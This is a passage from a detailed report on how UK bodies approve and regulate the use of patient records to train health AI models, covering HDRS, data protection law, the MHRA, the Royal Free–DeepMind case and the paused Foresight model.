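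Much Scottish research uses regional safe havens, another name for secure data environments. At one of these, the Health Informatics Centre (HIC), an ethics committee has approved the general arrangements for studies of old, de-identified records. A project needs its own committee review only if it departs from those arrangements or contacts patients. The Lothian Research Safe Haven (LRSH) has a similar standing approval, and its local committee considers whether each use is "suitably justified and within public interest", according to LRSH's *Application Process*. As in England, judging the purpose of an individual model is mostly left to the custodian.

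In Wales, an independent panel that includes members of the public reviews proposals to use the SAIL Databank. SAIL also helped write the *Five Safe Data Access Request application form* with NHS Digital, Public Health Scotland and other bodies. The form groups common questions under the Five Safes so that custodians can ask for the same information, though they may still reach different decisions on the same answers.

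### What the Health Data Research Service decides

Researchers mostly complain about how long this process takes. In June 2026, Melanie Ivarsson, chief executive of the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry that she had heard of people who had one or even two children, took full maternity leave and returned to find their data still unavailable.

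The government announced HDRS in April 2025, after a review by Cathie Sudlow called for a UK-wide approach to data access. The government committed £500 million and the research charity Wellcome added £100 million, according to the House of Lords Library. The money covers five years, and HDRS aims to support itself by about 2030, partly by charging for its services. It is a government-owned company and had nine staff in June.

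Its remit is to give researchers one entry point to health data from all four UK nations. It plans to start with GP, hospital, prescribing and death records. About half of its first-year funding goes to keeping existing infrastructure running, including England's regional secure data environments.

Ivarsson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that researchers would be able to train AI models only inside sealed environments. HDRS would require an audit of all activity and a review of any output before release. These are sensible rules about where training happens and what leaves the environment.

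HDRS had not yet decided who would approve projects, and Ivarsson said work on access, governance and controllership was still under way. She wanted fewer layers of approval and saw no point in "putting a front door on a bunch of different rooms". HDR UK already has a similar shared entry point, an online Gateway where researchers can apply for many datasets. Each custodian still makes its own decision, so HDR UK warns applicants that review times vary.

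To do much better, HDRS would need either to make some decisions itself or to persuade custodians to accept one another's. The drug industry would welcome progress on this. Its trade association, the ABPI, says in *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* that the UK already has the data and that the gaps are in governance, services and the connections between systems.

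By December 2026, HDRS was funding projects while other bodies still controlled access to the data. The eleven projects it announced that month include one linking 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records and one comparing children's treatment across fourteen hospitals. Another 43 projects will improve the underlying technology. HDRS says research access remains subject to "appropriate approvals, safeguards and controls", but the announcement does not make HDRS the body that gives those approvals.

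HDRS judges purposes in one sense, because it chooses what to fund. Its chair, Nicola Blackwood, told peers that projects must show early public benefit and have the potential to transform research in the long term. That is a reasonable test for spending public money, but not an audit of purpose.

The division of labour may change soon. Understanding Patient Data, a group that explains the use of health data to the public, says the government planned to reform both the approvals system and the 2002 regulations behind section 251 support by the end of 2026.

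### If the Health Bill passes

NHS England acquired its legal powers over national health data in 2023, when it merged with NHS Digital. The Health Bill would transfer them to the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care, according to the government's *Health Bill data and digital functions fact sheet*. The admissions team's request for hospital records would then go to a government department. Civil servants would presumably handle it, perhaps the same people who do so now. The department would have to take over the AGD or replace it, because NHS England, which the AGD advises, would no longer exist.

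The Secretary of State would also take on NHS England's duty to promote innovation in health services, which the government's *Health Bill role and functions of the restructured DHSC fact sheet* describes as becoming broader. NHS England already combines this duty with making data decisions. Under the bill, the minister would make those decisions, whereas today a minister who dislikes one has to put pressure on a separate organisation.

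Control of GP records could also change. In Cheshire and Merseyside, a practice that disliked the medication study could withdraw its patients. Practices may lose that power if the single patient record makes central government the controller of the copy that researchers use. The admissions team would then have far fewer agreements to negotiate, but patients would no longer have a local practice that could refuse the use of their records. Blackwood told peers that the public felt an "appropriate discomfort" about one controller holding all the data in one place.

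The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October, when The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) called for amendments. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it from the start* (2026) was still arguing over what the bill should contain. In *Health Bill released*, the law firm Hill Dickinson expected the bill to be in force by April 2027 at the latest, and NHS England decides until it is.

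### Can a promoter of data use also judge it?

medConfidential thinks ministers will have too much say. Its briefing on HDRS points to a job advertisement describing decisions as "directly accountable to Ministers", and medConfidential's *HDRUK as England plus 3* (2025) warns that Westminster politicians will decide how medical notes are used. According to the *Health Data Research Service candidate pack*, the company's board makes the main decisions except those reserved to the health department as shareholder.

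The incentives favour approval. HDRS has to earn fees to support itself, and Ivarsson expects to commit first to a target of faster access. If HDRS also decided on research purposes, every refusal would cost it income and every hard question would delay access. Some existing custodians have a similar conflict. CPRD, for instance, sells licences to use its data and also approves the studies that use it.

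A body that is blamed for every misuse of data but gets no credit for treatments the data helped to find will tend to refuse too many requests. That caution harms patients, although the harm is harder to see. Custodians know the flaws in their own records, and HDRS needs public trust to survive, so a scandal could harm it far more than losing a fee.

Fear of scandal gives HDRS a strong reason to protect privacy but little reason to check whether a project has chosen a bad prediction target. A leak of patient records makes headlines, while a badly chosen target is unlikely to make the news, and the custodian that approved it may never find out about the error.

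The reply is a good argument for involving custodians in the judgement, but not for leaving it to them alone. An independent group could publish its advice before each major decision, and the decision-maker could explain in writing any departure from it. medConfidential also wants a single public register of all data uses, including those of HDRS and the regional environments. The register would be more useful if it also listed refusals and the reasons for them, because a list of approved projects cannot show whether a custodian ever refuses one.

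## What do the data protection and medical device regulators do, and when?

After approving a project, a data custodian can do little more than end the team's access to its data. Two national regulators have stronger powers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine an organisation or order it to stop using personal data, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can keep a medical device off the market. Neither would normally hear of the admissions model before the team trains it.

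### What data protection law requires before training

Data protection law covers the admissions team as soon as it handles personal data, but the team doesn't need a licence from the ICO. The team and the data controllers assess their own compliance, and the ICO may check it later.

Researchers first need a lawful basis for using patients' data. A university or an NHS trust will usually rely on its public task, meaning work it does in the public interest under powers the law gives it. A company will more often rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the patients' interests. Health data need a second justification because the law treats them as especially sensitive. Scientific research with proper safeguards can provide one, and none of these justifications requires the patients' consent.

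The next rule, purpose limitation, bars an organisation from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Under a related rule, data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Organisations mostly read this rule as a limit on how much data they take, but one could also argue from it that past admissions are not adequate data for predicting who needs care.

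The law requires the ICO to review a project before training only if the controller's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce. The controller must then consult the ICO before starting. The ICO has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in a complex case, and it may give advice, issue a warning or forbid the work.

This safeguard depends on the controller's own view of the risk. A hospital that thinks a secure environment has reduced the risk to an acceptable level files the assessment and carries on. It has an incentive to think so, because otherwise it could have to wait three months. Teams can volunteer for help from the ICO, for example through its sandbox for new uses of data, but those that most need checking probably won't ask.

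### Audits, orders and fines

Most ICO investigations begin with a complaint, a reported breach or a news story. The ICO's inquiry into Foresight, for instance, began when the developers already had the data.

The ICO can audit an organisation by agreement or compel it to accept an audit. It can also demand information and order an organisation to change or stop what it is doing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to call people for interview, require documents and commission reports from "approved persons", according to the law firm Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026). These reports could be useful for AI, because an outside specialist could test a trained model for memorised patient details.

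The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher. An NHS trust is unlikely to pay close to that, because since 2022 the ICO has mostly reprimanded public bodies to avoid taking money from the services people use. It is less lenient with private suppliers. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, which supplies software to the NHS, £3.07 million for security failings that came to light after a ransomware attack.

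According to Bevan Brittan, the Court of Appeal recently ruled that a data controller must protect data from which it can identify people, even if an attacker could not. Attackers had taken transaction details for more than 5.6 million payment cards from the retailer DSG, but nothing that identified the cardholders, and DSG argued that the details were therefore not personal data. By the same reasoning, a hospital that keeps the key to its coded patient records must protect the coded file too, even against thieves who could never match it to a patient.

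### What counts as scientific research?

Data protection law gives researchers more freedom than most other users of personal data, so it matters who counts as a researcher. Since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR has defined scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific". According to the official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), work that meets this test qualifies whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. This is a more limited change than it may seem, because the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework* points out that it brings the law's main text into line with regulators' guidance and the law's existing recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation.

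Under the definition, public health studies must also be in the public interest, but other research need not be. This makes the definition looser than NHS England's test of whether a use will serve care or promote health.

Draft guidance published in February, the ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026), proposes four criteria:

- **Scientific objective:** the work aims at a meaningful improvement for a whole field, beyond the organisation doing it.
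- **Scientific method:** the researchers plan and document the work properly and follow the field's ethical standards.
- **Uncertainty:** even an expert could not be sure of the outcome in advance.
- **Transferability:** the work produces knowledge that others could use, even if nobody publishes it.

The admissions team would probably meet all four. A hospital that adapts a purchased model for its own wards might not, because the ICO treats tweaking an existing technology as evidence that the work isn't research.

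The guidance also includes an example that seems more generous than the criteria. A company that verifies identities by comparing faces with ID photographs finds that its software is less accurate for some groups. It investigates and uses the results only to improve its own algorithm. The ICO accepts this as scientific research, although it is hard to see what the wider field gains if the company keeps the results to itself. Companies that sell health models could reasonably take the example to cover much of their routine product improvement.

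All four criteria ask whether the work is science, so they would not catch a badly chosen prediction target.

Under one of the ICO's exclusions, work is less likely to count as research if it uses people's information to make decisions about those same people, unless it is approved medical research. If GPs start calling patients during the study because of their scores, and those patients' records are also in the training data, the team would want to rely on the medical research exception. That exception generally requires approval from an ethics committee, so a team with no duty to seek ethics review may still have a legal reason to ask for one.

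The ICO and the HRA also use the word "research" for different purposes. The HRA uses it to decide which projects need review, while the ICO uses it to decide which may use the more flexible data rules. Under the ICO's guidance, a hospital's new staffing model might count as "experimental development", and therefore as research, even if the hospital calls it service improvement. In its two-year AI plan, the HRA promises to explain more clearly where its own boundary lies but does not mention the ICO's.

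### Reusing patient records

GPs and hospitals create records to look after patients, so training a model is a new purpose. The 2025 Act treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller follows the research safeguards.

The rule is stricter if the controller originally relied on consent under data protection law to collect the data. Reusing them for research then generally needs fresh consent. This will rarely affect projects that use NHS records, because the NHS mostly relies on public task, not consent, as its legal basis for handling them. It matters much more to a health app company that wants to train a model on its users' data. Data collected for one research project may sometimes be reused for another, but *Using personal data in research*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, advises judging each case separately.

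The Act also relaxed the rules on decisions a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, but kept the general prohibition on those that rely on health data or other sensitive categories of data. The prohibition would apply if the admissions model alone decided who got a GP appointment, but probably not if a GP properly considered each score.

None of this changes the common law duty of confidentiality, which the team must satisfy as well.

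### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The best-known British dispute over the purpose of sharing health data with an AI company began in September 2015. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, signed an agreement with DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind was to build Streams, a phone app that would alert clinicians when blood tests showed signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function.

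From November 2015 the trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, some going back five years. The records covered far more than kidney tests. New Scientist obtained the agreement and reported in April 2016 that the data would include information about HIV, drug overdoses and abortions.

Streams applied a formula that the NHS had already adopted for reading blood tests. It did not use AI, and DeepMind did not train a model on the records to build it. The dispute was about DeepMind's reason for having the records.

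The trust said the purpose was direct care, meaning the treatment of individual patients. Hospital patients expect the staff treating them to read their notes, so the NHS relies on implied consent for this use. The trust also said DeepMind needed real records to check that the app was safe before clinicians relied on it. Google said there was no separate dataset of people with kidney conditions. These were serious arguments, since testing a safety tool on too little data could also harm patients.

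In February 2017 Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, told the trust that it had transferred the records to test the app, and that testing was not direct care. Clinicians could not rely on Streams while it was being tested, so any help it gave them was secondary. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records, which meant the trust could not rely on implied consent.

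The ICO announced on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It found that the trust had not given patients adequate notice, and it was not satisfied that the trust needed to share 1.6 million records to test the Streams app. It held the trust responsible as the data controller. The ICO did not fine the trust, which signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the work, show how it would respect confidentiality, assess the effects on privacy and commission an independent audit. The trust kept using Streams. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of the app at that time was lawful.

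Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people affected. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. To represent everyone in a single claim, Prismall had to rely on facts that applied to all of them, so he could not use details that made individual cases stronger. Some patients' records covered little more than a brief visit, and some patients had discussed their treatment publicly. The courts decided that a claim limited to those shared facts had no realistic prospect of success.

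When the ICO asked whether testing required so many records, it was doing part of a purpose audit, but it gave its answer about twenty months after the first transfer. Today the trust would have to complete a DPIA before transferring any records. It might still not consult the ICO, because if it was convinced that it was providing direct care, it could easily conclude that the remaining risk was low.

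### When does a model become a medical device?

The MHRA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's instructions and advertising are evidence of that intention.

The admissions model is probably not a medical device if a hospital uses it only to plan staffing, but it probably is one if a company sells it to GPs to find patients who need treatment. The MHRA made a similar distinction in recent guidance on software that listens to consultations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that a product intended only to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device under the current rules.

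Regulation usually begins after training because until then there is often no product to regulate. A university team may not yet know whether its model works or whether anyone will sell it. If the team or a company later wants to test the model as a device on patients, it must normally notify the MHRA at least 60 days before the clinical investigation starts, and the MHRA can object. Devices in the higher risk classes also need a certificate from an approved body, an organisation that the MHRA authorises to assess them.

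These assessors can ask where the training data came from and whether the patients in it resemble those the device is meant for. If they are dissatisfied, they can refuse a certificate, but the maker may already have spent years on the model. The prospect of refusal should make a sensible company choose its data carefully from the start. It has less effect on an academic team with no plans for a product.

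Some models never go to an outside assessor. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest risk class, declare their own compliance and then register with the MHRA. In Great Britain, a hospital that builds software to use on its own patients can also fall outside most device rules, because it does not place a product on the market.

### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body with no statutory powers. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. The government accepted all 44 on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It plans to publish a timetable for carrying them out by spring 2027.

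The commission thinks a single check before release suits products that stay the same, but AI may change after release and perform differently from one hospital to another. Its press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares its main proposal to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had been shown to work. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public way to look up a device's safety problems, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, which according to HTN would include fines. It found that many makers of AI software declare their products to be Class I, which leaves the risks poorly understood, and that some of these products may need more oversight before use.

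The press release does not propose any check of a dataset before training. The Professional Record Standards Body, which develops standards for health and care records, had argued for starting earlier. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, its evidence to the commission, opens with the point that "Data quality must come first".

Some recommendations could still influence which data developers choose. HTN reports that the commission treats health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. If the MHRA applies that strictly, developers will have to show that their models work for groups that are underrepresented in the records. Including those patients from the start will then be much easier than fixing the model later.

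The commission also wants makers to be able to agree planned updates with the MHRA in advance. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, and a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. If an update involves retraining on new patient records, as it may, the maker would have to go back to the data custodian, because the MHRA's agreement to the update would not give it a right to those records. Neither the MHRA nor the custodian would necessarily ask whether the new data still suited the original purpose.

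Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says in the commission's press release that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. Monitoring can catch a decline, but it may not reveal that a model was trained to predict the wrong thing. If the admissions model systematically misses sick people who never reach hospital, and the hospital monitors it by counting admissions, the model will keep looking accurate for years.

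The proposal for supervised early use also raises the question of what counts as research. Hospitals would use a model on real patients while collecting evidence about whether it works, much as they would in a study. If they treat this as ordinary care or service evaluation, an ethics committee may never review it. The Health Research Authority's chief executive, Matt Westmore, has described the boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care as "increasingly blurred". The authority says the commission recognised its role in helping organisations understand the rules, but clearer advice will not settle who should review a model that falls between research and routine care.

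Developers can already try out new approaches with regulators in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for AI medical devices. Its third phase opened for applications on the day of the government's response, with three more years of funding. This phase covers monitoring devices after hospitals start using them, so it is of little use to a team still choosing its training data.

### What the National Data Guardian can do

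Under a 2018 Act, the National Data Guardian can publish guidance that NHS bodies in England must take into account, but cannot fine anyone or stop a project. Research teams do not need the Guardian's approval, so the Guardian sees a project before training only if someone asks for advice or the project attracts attention.

The current Guardian, Nicola Byrne, mostly advises ministers and NHS bodies. In October 2026 she wrote to the health innovation minister about the Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from NHS organisations. She asked the government to give substantial weight to public and professional trust when it evaluates suppliers, and to base its decisions on clear evidence of benefits and limitations (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). She did not recommend a particular outcome for the contract.

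Caldicott's letter to the Royal Free identified the weakness in the trust's argument five months before the ICO announced its finding, although this kind of advice is easy to ignore. A Guardian who could see large AI projects before training might identify such problems in time to prevent them, but reviewing every project would take a much bigger office.

### Watchdogs without legal powers

Trade associations can write codes of conduct and expel members who break them. A code carries more weight if the ICO approves it under data protection law, because an independent body must then monitor private companies that sign up. An NHS buyer can also write a voluntary code into a contract. Otherwise, a company that breaks a code mostly risks harm to its reputation.

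Industry has more influence over the rules themselves. ABHI, a trade body for health technology companies, contributed to one of the commission's working groups. When the commission published its evidence, the technology trade association techUK wrote that industry's priorities were "well represented" in it. Companies know a lot about how their products fail, so regulators should listen to them, but patients whose records train the models have no comparable organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a frequent critic of how institutions review AI, also took part in the commission's discussions.

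Professional bodies can train and advise their members. The Royal College of Radiologists, for example, is planning a national lecture series on AI for all doctors. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, cannot veto a research project, but it can advise GPs not to share their patients' records, and GPs can refuse because they are data controllers. The General Medical Council has legal powers only over doctors, so it could not discipline an engineer who chose a bad prediction target.

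Campaign groups rely on publicity, complaints and occasionally the courts. In evidence to the government in 2026, medConfidential quoted the Goldacre review on why very large datasets are riskier. Removing names protects people less in a national dataset than in a small sample. As a rough illustration, suppose a dishonest researcher knows three facts about someone and finds exactly one match in a sample of 5% of the population. The rest of the population could contain another 19 matches, so the researcher can be only about 5% sure of having the right person. If the data cover the whole population, a single match is certain to be that person.

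medConfidential wants patients to be able to see every use of their data, with a single button to turn off the uses they are allowed to refuse. That would work well for future projects. It would do much less about a model that somebody had already trained.

Since 19 June 2026, people have also had a legal right to complain directly to the organisation that controls their data. They can use this right only if they know about the project, and in the Royal Free case most patients did not know until a journalist told them.

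## What went wrong with the Foresight model?

Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's next medical event. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a national version on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England paused the project in May 2025 after GPs' leaders objected that it used GP data collected for COVID-19 research. The dispute is about whether the researchers were allowed to use those data to build such a general model, and who had agreed to it. Nobody has reported a leak of patient data.

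### From London hospitals to the whole of England

*Foresight* (2022) describes the first version of the model, a hospital project that used doctors' free-text notes from King's College Hospital, covering 1999 to January 2021, and notes on people with serious mental illness from the South London and Maudsley trust. It also used a public dataset from critical care units in the United States. Software called CogStack retrieved the notes, and a program called MedCAT picked out the medical concepts in them for the model to learn from.

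The national version uses coded records instead of notes. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025), a set of slides for a talk, explains that the model treats a patient's history rather like a sentence. Each diagnosis, procedure or other coded event becomes a token, the equivalent of a word, and further tokens mark the patient's age and the passing of time. The model learns to predict the next token in a patient's history, from a vocabulary of about 40,000. Its parameters started as random numbers, so everything it learned came from NHS records.

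To estimate a patient's risk, the researchers generate many possible futures from the same history. If 12 out of 100 include a stroke, the estimated risk is 12%.

The model has 243 million parameters, about five times as many as the one in which Stibbe and colleagues found little memorisation. Training took four days on eight graphics processors.

Accounts of the training data vary. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives more than 10 billion events, recorded from November 2018 to December 2023. The slides give about 8 billion events from eight datasets. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion events and only 51 million patients. The team may have counted at different stages or by different rules.

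Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, argued that a model meant to help all patients must be trained on data from all kinds of patients, according to pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*. This is a strong argument for national data. Foresight's first version was trained on data from about 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would affect about 15 people in a group that size, but 570 in a population of 57 million.

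All the national training took place in NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the records or the model. The trained model also had to stay in the environment, and NHS staff had to check any results before they left it. The project seems to have followed the security rules fairly well.

### The announcement and the pause

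The research centres involved announced the project on 7 May 2025. According to NIHR Maudsley Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), the model would predict outcomes "for patient groups across England", such as hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses. The announcement presented this as a step towards preventing illness across the health service. A GP reading it could easily have missed that the data were available only for COVID-19 research.

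Eight days later, NHS England told the Advisory Group for Data (AGD) about the project. According to NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025), members heard that this use of data was "novel", that other researchers might want to do something similar, and that staff were looking at how to govern such projects. NHS England was updating the group and did not ask for its advice. The model had already been trained, so advice could have affected only what happened next.

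On 29 May, NHS England received an email from a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for family doctors. The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO and to stop using the data in the meantime. NHS England paused the project the same day, although many accounts date the pause to June, when the news came out.

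David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research were training an AI model, and that it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that patients needed to trust that nobody was using their data beyond what they had "given permission for". The worry is reasonable, but Hawthorne's wording is misleading, because nobody had asked individual patients for permission to use their records in the pandemic dataset.

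NHS England replied that only approved researchers had worked on the data, inside its secure environment. It also said that the GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the BMA and the RCGP, had reviewed the data sharing agreement behind the project, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Even if both statements are true, they don't answer the GPs' complaint, because the group could have reviewed the agreement without knowing about Foresight.

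The pause stopped further work on the model, but it came too late to keep any patient's record out of the training.

### Who approved Foresight?

Foresight was one of many projects under a single 2020 data sharing agreement. The agreement covers a consortium of universities studying how COVID-19 affects people with heart disease and other conditions. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute HDR UK, leads the consortium.

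Researchers took their proposals to the consortium's own Approvals and Oversight Board instead of applying to NHS England for each project. Baroness Merron, a health minister, said in a written answer to Parliament that a project could proceed only if both the whole board and NHS England's representative on it approved (Merron, 2025, *NHS*). Her second written answer lists about 70 projects, including Foresight, and confirms that neither the AGD nor its predecessor reviewed any of them individually (Merron, 2025, *Medical Records*).

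| Body | What it reviewed | What it did about Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Digital's independent advisers, the AGD's predecessor | The agreement, several times between June 2020 and November 2022 | Nothing; it did not review individual projects |
| GP Profession Advisory Group | The agreement, in June 2020 and July 2021 | Nothing known; medConfidential dates the project's start to 2023 |
| Consortium's Approvals and Oversight Board | Each project | Approved it |
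| NHS England's representative on the board | Each project | Approved it, as the procedure required |
| AGD | In February 2024, NHS England told it of an amendment to the agreement | Heard about the project after the announcement |

medConfidential puts most of the blame on HDR UK. In its complaint to the ICO, medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it argues that HDR UK behaved as though it could do as it liked with the data. Merron's account doesn't support that. NHS England had someone on the board who could have stopped the project, so it shares responsibility for the decision. It is unclear how much that person knew about the researchers' wider hopes for the model.

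The complaint also quotes NHS England's published description of its process, under which any application that includes GP data gets "an additional review" by the GP group. NHS England could reply that the application in question was the agreement, which the group did review. But then advice given in July 2021 would cover any project the board approved years later, including an AI model that nobody had proposed at the time. Most GPs would probably have expected the group to see each new project.

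The arrangement made sense in 2020, when doctors needed to know quickly which heart patients were most at risk from the virus and 70 separate applications would have taken a lot of time. According to medConfidential, which quotes the consortium's procedures, the board took about a month on average to decide. Members of the public also took part in its reviews. It is less clear why a large AI project needed the same shortcut three years later.

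The project would also have been hard for outsiders, including GPs, to find. According to medConfidential, NHS England's register of data uses had an entry for the agreement but none for Foresight, which appeared on the data science centre's website instead.

### Was it COVID-19 research?

NHS Digital built a national collection of GP records for pandemic planning and research under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020. A direction is a formal instruction from the health secretary that gives NHS England the power to collect particular data. According to medConfidential, the collection holds the coded GP history of every patient in England who has not opted out at their practice. Researchers could use it only for purposes related to COVID-19.

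Whether the training was lawful therefore depends partly on what counts as a purpose related to COVID-19. The direction limits use of the data to such purposes, however good the science. This limit is separate from the general data protection rules, which make it fairly easy to reuse records for research.

The researchers had a serious case that Foresight was COVID-19 research. The consortium listed it as a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic" in a report from April 2025, before anyone complained, so they did not invent the link to COVID-19 in response to complaints. They planned to test how well the model predicted about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and over the whole of 2023. They also planned to check whether accuracy varied with age, sex, ethnicity and the phase of the pandemic, and to compare the model with a much simpler one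 that ignores the order of events.

A broad model makes some sense for pandemic research because the pandemic also harmed people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying operations and keeping patients away from their GPs. To measure those indirect effects, researchers need to look at many diseases and compare with records from before the pandemic.

The slides also give three aims for the project, and only the second mentions COVID-19. The first is to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data, and the third is to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use its data. Ellershaw and colleagues' poster lists forecasting demand, sorting patients by risk and imitating clinical trials as applications. NHS England's case study includes a plan to expand the model's uses "beyond COVID-19-related research". This would have needed a new permission, and the researchers acknowledge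 in their slides that the data were available only for COVID-19 research at the time.

The researchers did plan to use COVID-19 in testing the model, but it seems to have been a fairly small part of why they built it. This matters more for a model than for an ordinary study. A study of strokes after COVID-19 produces a finding on that subject, whereas Foresight can predict any event in its vocabulary, whatever purpose its developers gave when they asked for the data. The agreement could forbid other uses, but the model would still be capable of them.

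### How the AGD judged eight similar projects

The AGD never gave an opinion on Foresight, but NHS England soon asked it whether each of eight other projects should go ahead. NHS England had told the consortium that it could start no new projects under the agreement, according to the minutes for 5 June in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). The eight projects were already in the consortium's own review.

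The AGD considered them on 12 June and supported four, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). For each one, it asked whether COVID-19 was central enough to the work:

- It supported a study of how patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, used healthcare before and after the pandemic.
- It supported a study of heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty, but wanted the researchers to remove references to future research, which would be out of scope.
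- It did not support a study of dental visits to emergency departments, because parts of it were out of scope and COVID-19 was not central enough.
- It did not support a study of hospital and ambulance use in the last year of life, because the purpose was too broad.

medConfidential told the ICO that the AGD had not supported "the majority" of the projects. In fact the group split them evenly. medConfidential also describes them as projects that HDR UK had already approved, and takes the result as proof that the consortium's standards were too low. NHS England's minutes describe them as still in review, so the consortium might have rejected or improved some of them itself.

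Even so, the AGD found weaknesses in all eight. None of the documents made clear which datasets the researchers would use, a basic omission from a proposal to use a whole country's GP records. The AGD also asked for checks that each project took no more data than it needed.

One supported project is a useful comparison for Foresight because its aims included better models for predicting stroke and dementia. The AGD accepted that this was within scope but wanted the researchers to concentrate on COVID-19. It also asked whether the model had any commercial purpose, which might break the agreement.

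The AGD then advised NHS England that, in general, project applications should be open about any plan to create a model, and whoever controls the data should know how people will use the model's outputs after the project ends. The group also warned that the training data would not be readily available once the programme closed, making the work hard to repeat. It asked NHS England to find out whether any of the eight projects would use AI.

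By these standards, the AGD would probably have objected to Foresight as its developers announced it. The group had objected to a mention of future research in a study of heart attacks, and Foresight's developers planned to extend a national model beyond COVID-19. A narrower version might have passed, with a clear COVID-19 question and no promises about general prevention. The group's members often disagreed about where the limit lay, and two of them were willing to support three of the four projects that the majority rejected.

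HDR UK later revised the eight projects, and the AGD looked at them again, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long 2026 criticism of HDR UK and related organisations. medConfidential quotes the AGD as asking NHS England to review any future changes carefully, so that the projects stayed within the 2020 directions. Researchers could evidently fix most of these problems once someone pointed them out.

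### What the ICO concluded

NHS England's data protection officer began a review when the project stopped. Data protection officers must be free to act independently, but this one was reviewing a decision by their own employer. NHS England gave the AGD another update in a confidential session on 7 August 2025, according to its *AGD minutes* (2025).

The ICO was already looking into a complaint from the BMA when medConfidential sent its own on 6 July. Much of medConfidential's complaint concerned fairness and openness, but it also used the example of a woman who has had three or more children to explain why the group considers the records personal data. The dataset leaves out the children's dates of birth but keeps the dates of her maternity care, and hardly anyone else will have the same set of dates. Someone who recognised her from them could read the rest of her medical history.

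medConfidential is also the source for what the ICO decided. By its account, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and that HDR UK was not, which removed the basis for the complaint against HDR UK. It says the ICO also found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules. But the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, medConfidential says, because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was.

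If medConfidential's account is right, the ICO settled the most important question by relying on the organisations that had approved the project. That would be disappointing, but medConfidential was a complainant describing a decision it disliked, and the ICO may have had better reasons than this account suggests. When someone asked for the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

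The AGD's minutes also complicate the finding about the data controller. They list sixteen universities as data controllers under the agreement, including UCL and King's, but neither NHS England nor HDR UK. Different organisations can be controllers for different stages, so NHS England might be the controller for supplying the data and the universities for the research. In practice, HDR UK organised the approvals, NHS England held the records and the universities had legal responsibility for the projects. Each could reasonably have assumed that another had checked whether a general AI model fitted the direction.

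### The preprint and the new direction

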